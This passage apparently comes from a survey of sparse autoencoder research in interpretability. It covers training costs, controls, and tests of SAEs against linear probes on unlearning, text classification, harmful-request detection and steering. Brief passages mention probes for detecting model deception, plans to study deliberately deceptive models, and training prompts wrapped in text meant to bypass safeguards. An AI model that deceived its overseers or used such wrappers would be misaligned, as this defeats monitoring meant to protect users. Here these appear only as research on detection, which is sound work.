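That would use up most of the $12,000 computing budget of a MATS scholar in 2026. A smaller control is much cheaper. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million parameters. Training it on 4 billion tokens would take about 5 chip-hours and producing the activations about 58, which together would cost $75 to $125. So money alone can't explain why a researcher would skip a random control on a small model. She would also have to set up a training run, wait for it and convince readers that she had trained the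 SAE properly, while a student who downloads an SAE doesn't have to do any of this.

Some controls randomize the SAE instead of the language model. A researcher can scramble the directions in a downloaded SAE without training anything, but the result reconstructs activations so badly that almost any trained SAE would beat it. A more demanding control requires new training, because it leaves only part of the SAE random and trains the rest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines and also tests them on artificial data for which the researchers know the true features. Tests on artificial data also require new SAEs, but these can be small, and the tests don't need a large language model.

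Checking whether a latent appears again when training is repeated requires several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, or seed. Training five for one site in Gemma 2 9B would take 1,025 chip-hours, or about $1,200 to $2,100. An outsider adding seeds to the original Gemma Scope would have to use different training text, because Google's is proprietary. If a latent then failed to appear, the cause could be the text or the seed. Llama Scope avoids this problem because its code and text are public. Sharkey and colleagues list open training data and copies with different seeds among the features of an ideal language model for shared research. The same features make an SAE suite easier to test.

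| Test | What it needs besides the language model | How much a released SAE helps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a linear probe | One SAE and labeled examples | Removes almost all of the training cost |
| Steering comparison | One SAE, a way to choose latents and a way to score outputs | Removes almost all of the training cost |
| Check of feature labels | One SAE, varied text and a person or model to judge | Removes almost all of the training cost |
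| Check for unsuitable training data | An SAE trained on better data | Provides a starting point |
| Random language model | A new SAE for the randomized model | Provides only the trained SAE for comparison |
| Repeat with other seeds | Several otherwise identical SAEs | Helps little unless the suite includes extra seeds |
| Artificial data with known features | New SAEs, usually small | Helps little |

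Open releases therefore made some adversarial studies much easier, while others still took nearly as much computing power and time as before. For those, training libraries saved researchers from writing the code, but researchers still had to run the training and wait for it to finish. Google DeepMind narrowed the gap in December 2025 by including SAE copies trained with different seeds at four layers of each model in Gemma Scope 2. It still released no SAEs for randomized models, although training one at a single layer of a small model would have taken very little computing power compared with the rest of the suite.

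### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ on when adversarial studies should have appeared and who should have run them. If openness mattered most, outsiders should have published baseline comparisons within months of July 2024, mostly using released SAEs, while studies that needed new SAEs should have come later or used smaller models. If incentives mattered most, adversarial studies should have been rare compared with applications, even when they required no more resources. If prestige mattered most, outsiders could still have run early tests, but few people should have noticed them.

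The early record does not clearly favor any of the three accounts. Casper and Potts both published warnings in 2024, but neither reported an experiment. Conmy and Nanda compared latents with steering vectors inside Google DeepMind that April. In December, Nanda gave a talk on the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems, three months before his team announced its change of priorities. So at least one prominent supporter was publicly discussing the method's weaknesses while it was at its most popular.

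A second disagreement is about whether shared labels and benchmarks skewed the results. When many teams rely on the same labels and scores, a single flaw can affect all their papers. This has already happened to some extent with SAEBench, which became the standard set of SAE benchmarks and includes the two measures that Chanin found seriously flawed. Its builders included Lin of Neuronpedia, Bloom of SAELens, Nanda, Marks and Chanin himself, so a small group supplied both the tools and the benchmarks.

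On the incentive account, shared tools should have made SAEs look better than they were, for example because labels exaggerated how well latents matched concepts. But poor labels can also make SAEs look worse. If researchers choose latents for a steering test by their labels and the labels are wrong, the SAE may lose to other methods even though it contains a latent that would have worked. The easily run adversarial studies that count as a success on the openness account would then be unreliable.

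Potts values benchmarks mainly as a way to reduce the influence of prestige. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had argued that interpretability is too young for fixed standards and needs room to explore. Potts partly agrees, but he thinks that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. If an unknown researcher's idea does well on a shared test, people will at least consider it. He also accepts that benchmarks can lead people to keep refining old ideas. That would produce the same hill-climbing that worried Smith and colleagues, so a benchmark's usefulness depends heavily on what it measures.

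Finally, the accounts differ on whether researchers responded to evidence or to prominent voices. In a discussion of the March 2025 post, a member of Google DeepMind's team said that the test on harmful requests was only one reason the team changed its mind. SAEs had also failed at several other practical tasks and shown problems such as absorption and missing features, and most of their successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. The team was therefore responding to evidence, including results from outside the company.

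Marks questioned what the test on harmful requests could show. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. He thought the result revealed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. The DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap between SAEs and probes suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

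*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (June 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, such as detecting or steering them, while the positive results concern finding concepts nobody had specified. This distinction can be used to test what guided researchers. If they followed the evidence, they should have given up SAEs mainly for detection and steering and kept them for discovery, but if they followed prominent voices, they should have dropped SAEs for every purpose soon after March 2025.

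Even the prominent researchers did not recommend dropping SAEs altogether. Smith and colleagues said SAEs were not useless and future work on them would be valuable. Potts says Anthropic seemed to abandon SAEs for transcoders and crosscoders in March 2025, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE from its fellowship program that June. If many researchers abandoned SAEs entirely, they went further than the laboratories they were supposedly following.

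The timing makes it hard to measure how much attention outside critics would have received without Google DeepMind's post. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared in February 2025, about a month before the post. Few people could have read the paper, repeated the experiments and changed their plans before a famous laboratory published a similar conclusion. Potts's claim that outside criticism had little influence therefore depends mostly on how researchers treated the warnings of 2024, when critics had good arguments but few experiments to support them.

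## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Between October 2024 and March 2025, three teams published the kind of experiments critics had lacked earlier in 2024. Each team compared SAEs with an established method on a practical task. The tasks were removing dangerous knowledge from a model, classifying text and detecting harmful requests. SAEs did worse in most of these comparisons, but researchers disagree about what the results imply for the method.

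### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use SAEs to make language models unlearn biology that could help someone make a weapon. Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau did the work as MATS scholars, and Arthur Conmy had helped make Gemma Scope. They studied the chat versions of two small Google models, using a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B and training their own for the older Gemma 2B.

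The test consisted of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, so the team kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 of the 560 questions it had answered correctly. Some of these still did not measure knowledge, since the model got 39 of them right in every order without seeing the question, perhaps because the options gave the answer away. The longest option is correct in 42 percent of the full set.

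To remove knowledge, the team picked certain latents and, whenever one was active, replaced its value with a fixed negative number. One latent in Gemma 2B responded to text about evolution and natural selection. When the team set it to zero while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99 percent. When they set it to about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer, while its score on unrelated questions stayed the same.

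If the answer had depended on this latent alone, setting it to zero should have been enough. A large negative value may work by pushing the activations into a range the model rarely produces. The team tested this by keeping the chosen latents as triggers but pushing the activations in random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In Gemma 2B, they worked as well as the latents' own directions, so the SAE may have served there mainly to detect biology questions.

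The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains three layers of the model to disrupt its activations on the unwanted subject and preserve them on other text. On Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues chose latents that were often active on the biology text but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Changing 10 to 20 of these latents removed about as much knowledge as RMU but did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The SAE method seemed to do less damage than RMU on a second measure, how well the model predicted ordinary web text.

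After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent, which suggests that RMU had partly broken the model's way of answering. Still, Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change in either the SAEs or the way researchers use them. Others have continued to work on SAE-based unlearning, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026).

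### Classifying text

The second study began as a two-week sprint in Neel Nanda's MATS stream. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels trained SAE probes, which are linear classifiers that take the values of latents as input instead of raw activations, on more than 60 datasets. With fewer than 34 training examples, SAE probes beat the best of five baselines in 35 percent of cases. When they flipped 30 percent of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40 percent of the datasets. They initially concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools.

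They reversed that conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published in February 2025. Both were at MIT, and they wrote the paper with Max Tegmark, also of MIT, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind. This version covered 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The team repeated the central experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope.

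For each task, the team trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to a small neural network. The team scored every classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

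Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best baseline using validation data, then measured its test score. They repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test score is what a practitioner would gain by having SAEs. They selected on validation data because comparing the highest test scores would favor SAEs, since many are available. If one baseline and ten SAE probes were equally good and their test scores differed only by chance, an SAE probe would have the highest score about 91 percent of the time, and a careless researcher would conclude that SAEs usually perform better.

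With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the tasks harder in ways that might favor SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one class much rarer than the other, but adding SAE probes still brought no average gain. They also flipped up to half of the labels. Validation data with wrong labels can't be used to pick the better method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

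SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on prompts translated into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. This failure may be partly specific to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained mostly on English text.

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then built a baseline that could also read the whole prompt:

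score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The vector q is trained to weight tokens by how much they matter, and v is trained to detect the relevant information in them. Adding this baseline to the candidates lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7 percent. Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from using more tokens, which does not require an SAE.

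Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had better reconstruction and sparsity, but they did only slightly better as probes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The most favorable result for SAEs came from a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent often disagreed with the dataset's labels and often seemed to be right. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority view as correct. By that standard, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The latent did far better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. It was useful for finding errors in the labels but no better as a general grammar checker. The team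 later found that logistic regression could also pick out sentences that were likely to be mislabeled.

A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines in this test. The team had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there. If the model does not represent a concept directly at that layer, no single latent will match it, but a baseline can still combine many weak signals. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that testing more layers would make a big difference.

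### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published Google DeepMind's test of its own SAEs. The team wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, because they expected SAE probes to work well on unfamiliar data.

The training data mixed harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. The team wrapped some of the harmful requests in text meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also included prompts that asked the model to do something harmless with alarming text. The shifted test set came from different sources and used wrappings and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 in the shifted test set.

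A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and more than 0.999 on the shifted set. The training score means little by itself. The probe has 3,584 weights and an offset, and a classifier of that size can almost always separate 4,046 points perfectly, even with random labels, unless the points fall into a special arrangement. The score on the shifted set is much more impressive, and it surprised the team.

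The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit that data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

The SAE itself had discarded some of the information. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which removes any limit on the number of latents. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the shifted set. In every 1,000 pairs from the shifted set, a probe on the true activations would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one at most once, while a probe on the reconstructions would do so nearly 50 times. An SAE can therefore discard information that has little effect on a probe's performance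 until the data changes.

SAEs did help prepare the test. In an early version, one of the best latents for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the linear probes benefited from this SAE-assisted cleanup, which slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. They thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

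### Why sparse probes were supposed to generalize

The team based its expectation on the differences between three kinds of pattern in training data. Some patterns are noise that disappears in any new sample. Others are spurious correlations, such as the question marks, which persist in similar data but not in data from another source. The rest are the true signal. With enough examples, any reasonable classifier learns to ignore noise, so performance on unfamiliar data depends on whether it relies on the true signal rather than spurious correlations.

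A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including a mixture of many small quirks. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would represent each concept with one latent or a small group of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the most important concepts.

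In hindsight, the team saw several ways this could fail. The SAE might miss the necessary concepts or learn them badly. A spurious pattern might also have a good latent, as the question marks did, and limiting the number of latents does not make a probe more likely to use one for danger than one for punctuation. Or harmful intent might depend on many concepts at once, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.

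A simple calculation shows how that last possibility could produce the DeepMind result. Suppose harmful intent shows up as 100 independent clues, each with its own perfect latent. Each clue varies with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is higher by δ in harmful prompts. A probe that adds up n clues has

AUC = Φ(δ √n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 1 in the training data, a probe with 20 clues scores 0.999 and one with all 100 scores almost exactly 1. Now suppose that unfamiliar wording weakens every clue to δ = 0.4. The probe with 100 clues still scores 0.998, but the one with 20 falls to 0.90. Both looked nearly perfect until the data changed.

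Nobody has shown that harmful intent works this way in Gemma. The drop in AUC for probes on the full reconstructions suggests that the SAEs caused at least part of the problem. But the example shows that a sparse probe's failure on new data isn't enough to conclude that the SAE is bad.

### Marks's objection

The same reasoning supports Sam Marks's view that even a perfect SAE might not have won this comparison. According to Marks, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would.

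Marks would accept a test in which a person looks at the latents and removes those that should not affect the answer. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed gender-related latents without labeled data that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this finding made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

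Kantamneni and colleagues had run a test close to the one Marks wanted. On three tasks where SAE probes generalized poorly, they had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their labels, then kept only the most relevant. For two of the tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, and the team concluded that irrelevant latents were not the main problem. However, the language model judged relevance from short labels, so a person who examined the latents closely might have done better.

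Marks's broader doubts about interpretability came partly from how he classified the winning method, the linear probe. He doesn't count a probe as an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it finds. In his view, the success of a probe used this way shows that the task did not require interpretability.

The DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks blamed SAEs mainly because they fell so far short of the linear probe, and would have been content if they had come close. He also said that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the result. The two positions are partly compatible, because the test is weak evidence about whether latents match real concepts in the model but stronger evidence about whether people should use SAEs to detect harmful requests.

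### DeepMind's reasons for stepping back

The probing results alone would not have changed Smith and colleagues' plans. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving people, they should already make something new and useful possible. A single failure could mean that the task was a poor fit, but repeated failures on different tasks were harder to explain that way. The team thought that a major advance should not have so much trouble beating baselines.

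The team also cited similar results from outside groups. Besides the work on unlearning, classification and steering, these included a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. SAEs also had known defects. Weak activations often had no clear meaning, and latents sometimes failed to activate on text that matched their description. The team doubted that all these defects could be fixed, although they said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

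They planned instead to compare models, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAEs if someone made substantial progress on the main defects. They also suggested looking for SAEs of acceptable quality that use much less compute, since a tool that gives a rough picture need not use as much as one meant to find a model's true concepts.

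### Known and unknown concepts

In June 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues at Cornell and UC Berkeley, attributed the losses to the difference between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Researchers who detect basketball players or remove knowledge of biological weapons already know which concept they are looking for. When Movva and others used SAEs to study what makes people click on a news headline, they were looking for unknown concepts and found several candidates.

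Peng and colleagues give a plausible reason for the losses. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a text than the original activations do, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage. When researchers already know the concept, they can also collect examples or ask a language model about it. But few simple methods produce a list of concepts to consider.

DeepMind researchers largely accepted that SAEs were better suited to discovery. One said in the discussion of the March post that most of the interesting applications involved discovery, but he was unsure whether it should be the field's central focus. According to a reply to Kantamneni and Engels, their results likewise mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery. Its author had hoped for more, and thought SAEs would be much less useful in practice if they captured the model's own concepts but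 not the ones people care about.

Simple methods have also caught up with SAEs on some discovery tasks, so the distinction is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression to find an unexpected flaw in a dataset. They ran the classifier over a large text collection and read the passages it scored highest. This revealed that the dataset's ChatGPT text usually ended with a period, while its human text often ended with a space. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately altered model.

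SAEs still have an advantage when several patterns are present. A linear probe gives a researcher one direction to study, and the most obvious pattern may dominate it. Kantamneni and Engels thought, but had not tested, that their simple method would miss a spurious pattern only second or third in importance in a dataset, whereas an SAE could list it as a separate latent.

### Favorable results and later work

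SAEs did win some comparisons with baselines. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with few labeled examples, turning off SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues called such successes somewhat niche, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes did better than linear probes on safety-related classification, but their SAE probes read the whole prompt while the linear probes read only one token. The same imbalance had inflated the SAE win rate in the MIT experiments.

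Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in its work on detecting personal information that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This concern is fair in general but doesn't fit the two best-known evaluations well. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and both they and DeepMind tested on data that differed from the training data.

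*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes can fail on the missing pair. SAEs fail too, even when trained on the correct answers. Sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation vector, recovers all three concepts. In this example, at least, the SAE fails because of its quick encoder, not because it uses a sparse dictionary.

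*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. A probe can have a high AUC despite this problem, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks prompts, not which threshold to use. DeepMind's near-perfect score therefore doesn't mean that linear probes have solved the task, though the probes' failures don't show that SAEs would do better.

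Some researchers still propose SAEs for safety tasks with known targets. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, argues for using them against prompts designed to bypass a model's refusal training.

### How soon the tests came, and who ran them

All three studies appeared within eight months of the release of Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024, and all of them used it.

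| | Published | SAEs | Authors who had also worked on Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | October 2024 | One from Gemma Scope and one of their own | 1 of 3 |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | February 2025 | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | 2 of 5 |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Gemma Scope, with and without further training on chats | 7 of 8 |

Gemma Scope mattered more for some of these studies than for others. Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAE, with about 16,000 latents, on 120 million tokens. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, that takes about two chip-hours and costs less than $4. They could have run a version of their study without Gemma Scope, although their SAE was trained on at most 3 percent as much text as Google's.

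Kantamneni and Engels depended on the release much more. They compared SAEs with up to a million latents in a two-week sprint. Training just three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, would take:

400 + 16 + 125 + 1,000 ≈ 1,540 chip-hours ≈ $1,850 to $3,100

The 400 hours are for producing the activations, assuming 8 billion tokens. With eight chips, this would have taken eight of the fourteen days before the first comparison could begin. A free suite made the project practical in a sprint, and the pair used the time to test SAEs as well as apply them.

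Such tests were still rare in February 2025, although researchers had been training SAEs on language models for well over a year. Kantamneni and colleagues, who published that month, knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each based on a single example, and only two in which they had failed to help. One of those two was the unlearning study. In the other, from September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that the ordinary neurons of GPT-2 small separated facts about geography better than the latents of openly released SAEs.

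The unlearning and classification studies were less independent than they look. Smith and colleagues cited them as parallel work by others, but each had at least one author who had helped build Gemma Scope, and both were MATS projects. The people involved did, however, have reasons to hope for a better result for SAEs. AxBench, the Stanford comparison of steering methods, is the clearest case of a separate group using the released SAEs to challenge the method.

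## Steering tests and the quality of shared feature labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., January 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several other ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept. SAEs scored far below the best of these methods. Other researchers later steered models much better with the same released SAEs by choosing latents differently, so part of the original gap seems to come from the feature labels, which AxBench took from Neuronpedia.

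### How AxBench compared the methods

In November 2024, the Stanford team copied the labels that Neuronpedia had generated for Gemma Scope latents from the text that activated them. A typical label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The team sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and used each label as a concept. To steer toward a concept with an SAE, they used the latent with that label.

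The other methods started from the wording of the label. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept in its answers. For most of the other methods, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the team added 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. A wrong label therefore hurt only the SAE. If a latent labeled "error messages" did something else, a prompt about error messages would still work, but amplifying the latent would not.

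The team steered by adding the latent's direction to the residual stream while the model answered ten everyday instructions. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five instructions and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relating to the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

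score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study that used the same scoring, gives two examples. With an "alcohol" latent amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

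| Method | Detection (AUC, average) | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Steering, average of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning by small learned edits to activations) | not tested | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning by small added matrices) | not tested | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
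| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on average. Subtracting one average activation from another also did better than SAEs, although neither method scored well. The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts, but steering along its direction worked even worse than steering with SAEs. The 2023 MATS participant had recalled the same pattern from his group's experiments.

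Wu and colleagues also used the training data to choose SAE latents. For each concept, they picked the latent whose activity best separated responses with the concept from responses without it. This raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, but slightly lowered its steering score. Evidently, a latent that detects a concept well is not always good for steering a model to produce it.

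The team partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels for the SAEs' poor results. They wrote that the labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they suggested repeating the test with better labels.

### What activates a latent and what it causes

Researchers already knew that a latent's effect on the output could differ from what activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had described a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it followed no simple pattern. Sharkey and colleagues warned that explanations based on strongly activating examples are correlational, not causal.

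In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how well feature labels predict the effects of steering. They amplified a latent, then two random ones, and asked a language model which of the three sets of outputs fitted the first latent's label. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the model chose correctly about 49 percent of the time with Neuronpedia's labels, compared with 33 percent by chance. Accuracy rose to about 57 percent with labels based only on the tokens that a latent's direction promotes, and combining both kinds of information worked best.

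For example, one latent is active on text about business competition but makes the model write about war. This combination suggests that the latent represents something like the "war" in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label that mentions only competition would lead a researcher to expect the wrong output.

In other cases, the label correctly describes the activating text, but steering with the latent still fails to produce the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma Scope latent at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". The tokens its direction promotes most are versions of "primary", and 82 percent of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among the top 20 promoted tokens. A language model that saw the activating text would very probably label the latent "the word primary", and that label should pass a detection test because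 text containing the word does activate the latent.

When the team amplified this latent moderately after the words "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher, and with strong amplification it repeated "school" over and over. The model continued the text as if the previous word had been "primary", so it produced words that usually follow "primary" instead of "primary" itself.

AxBench would give this latent a very low score. The response about a teacher doesn't contain the concept, and the strongly steered response isn't fluent, so both would probably score zero. A user couldn't tell this from the label. Adding the promoted tokens to the labeling prompt, as Neuronpedia began doing in June 2025, wouldn't help, because those tokens also point to "primary". The model turns "primary" into a prediction of "school" only in later layers, so a researcher has to amplify the latent to see the difference.

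The same paper describes the reverse case, a latent at layer 22 that promotes "hair". None of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among the tokens it promotes, so a label based on the activating tokens could easily fail to mention hair. Yet steering with the latent at a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. A researcher searching Neuronpedia for "hair" might therefore miss one of the better latents for making the model write about it.

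### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues proposed testing each latent before using it for steering. They give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly and check the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The output score depends on whichever of these tokens the model now ranks highest:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

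Each latent's score is the probability of a word that fits its label when the model is steered, minus the same probability without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. The "hair" latent scores 0.81, so the steered model gives a word for hair a probability of at least 81 percent. The "primary" latent scores 0.000005.

In a random sample from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about 60 percent of latents scored below 0.01. Latents in early layers mostly reflected the input, and those that strongly affected the output were more common in later layers. Testing a latent took about six seconds on one data-center chip, so testing all 131,072 latents in one of the wider SAEs would take about 218 hours. Reading a label on Neuronpedia takes no computing, which helps explain why researchers used labels first.

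The team then rescored the AxBench latents for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. The team bases its claim of a two- to threefold improvement on these results.

Much of that improvement came from other changes. Their SAE scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 without any filtering, so filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. They used a different language model as the judge and averaged each rating over the five responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench would give both responses zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and an overall score of 1.2.

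The filter also removes concepts from the test. The scores for LoRA and the other baselines cover all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE scores cover only those with a responsive latent. Filtering is reasonable for finding out which latents are worth using, but it doesn't help someone who needs a concept it removed.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, replied to AxBench more directly in May 2026. They stated in the full title of their paper that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They kept Gemma Scope's SAEs but replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had attached to posts on 11 of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, which covered subjects such as biology, cooking, law and sports.

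They first ran the posts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and recorded which latents were active at layers 17 and 32. For each latent and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent was active. If that share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting a tag, such as "baseball". They tried 19 thresholds for each pair of latent and tag and kept the best.

Next they scored how well the predictions matched the real tags:

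match score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + w × false alarms + misses)

The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags, and the researchers' settings made false alarms count heavily. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", which makes w about 20. One latent picks out 180 of them and 100 other posts, while a second picks out 100 of them and 10 other posts. With equal weights, the first latent scores 0.75 and the second 0.65, but with the heavier weight they score 0.15 and 0.40. The method gives higher scores to latents that are rarely active on anything else, even if they miss many posts about baseball. The researchers thought this suited the data, because people often mention a subject in a post without tagging it.

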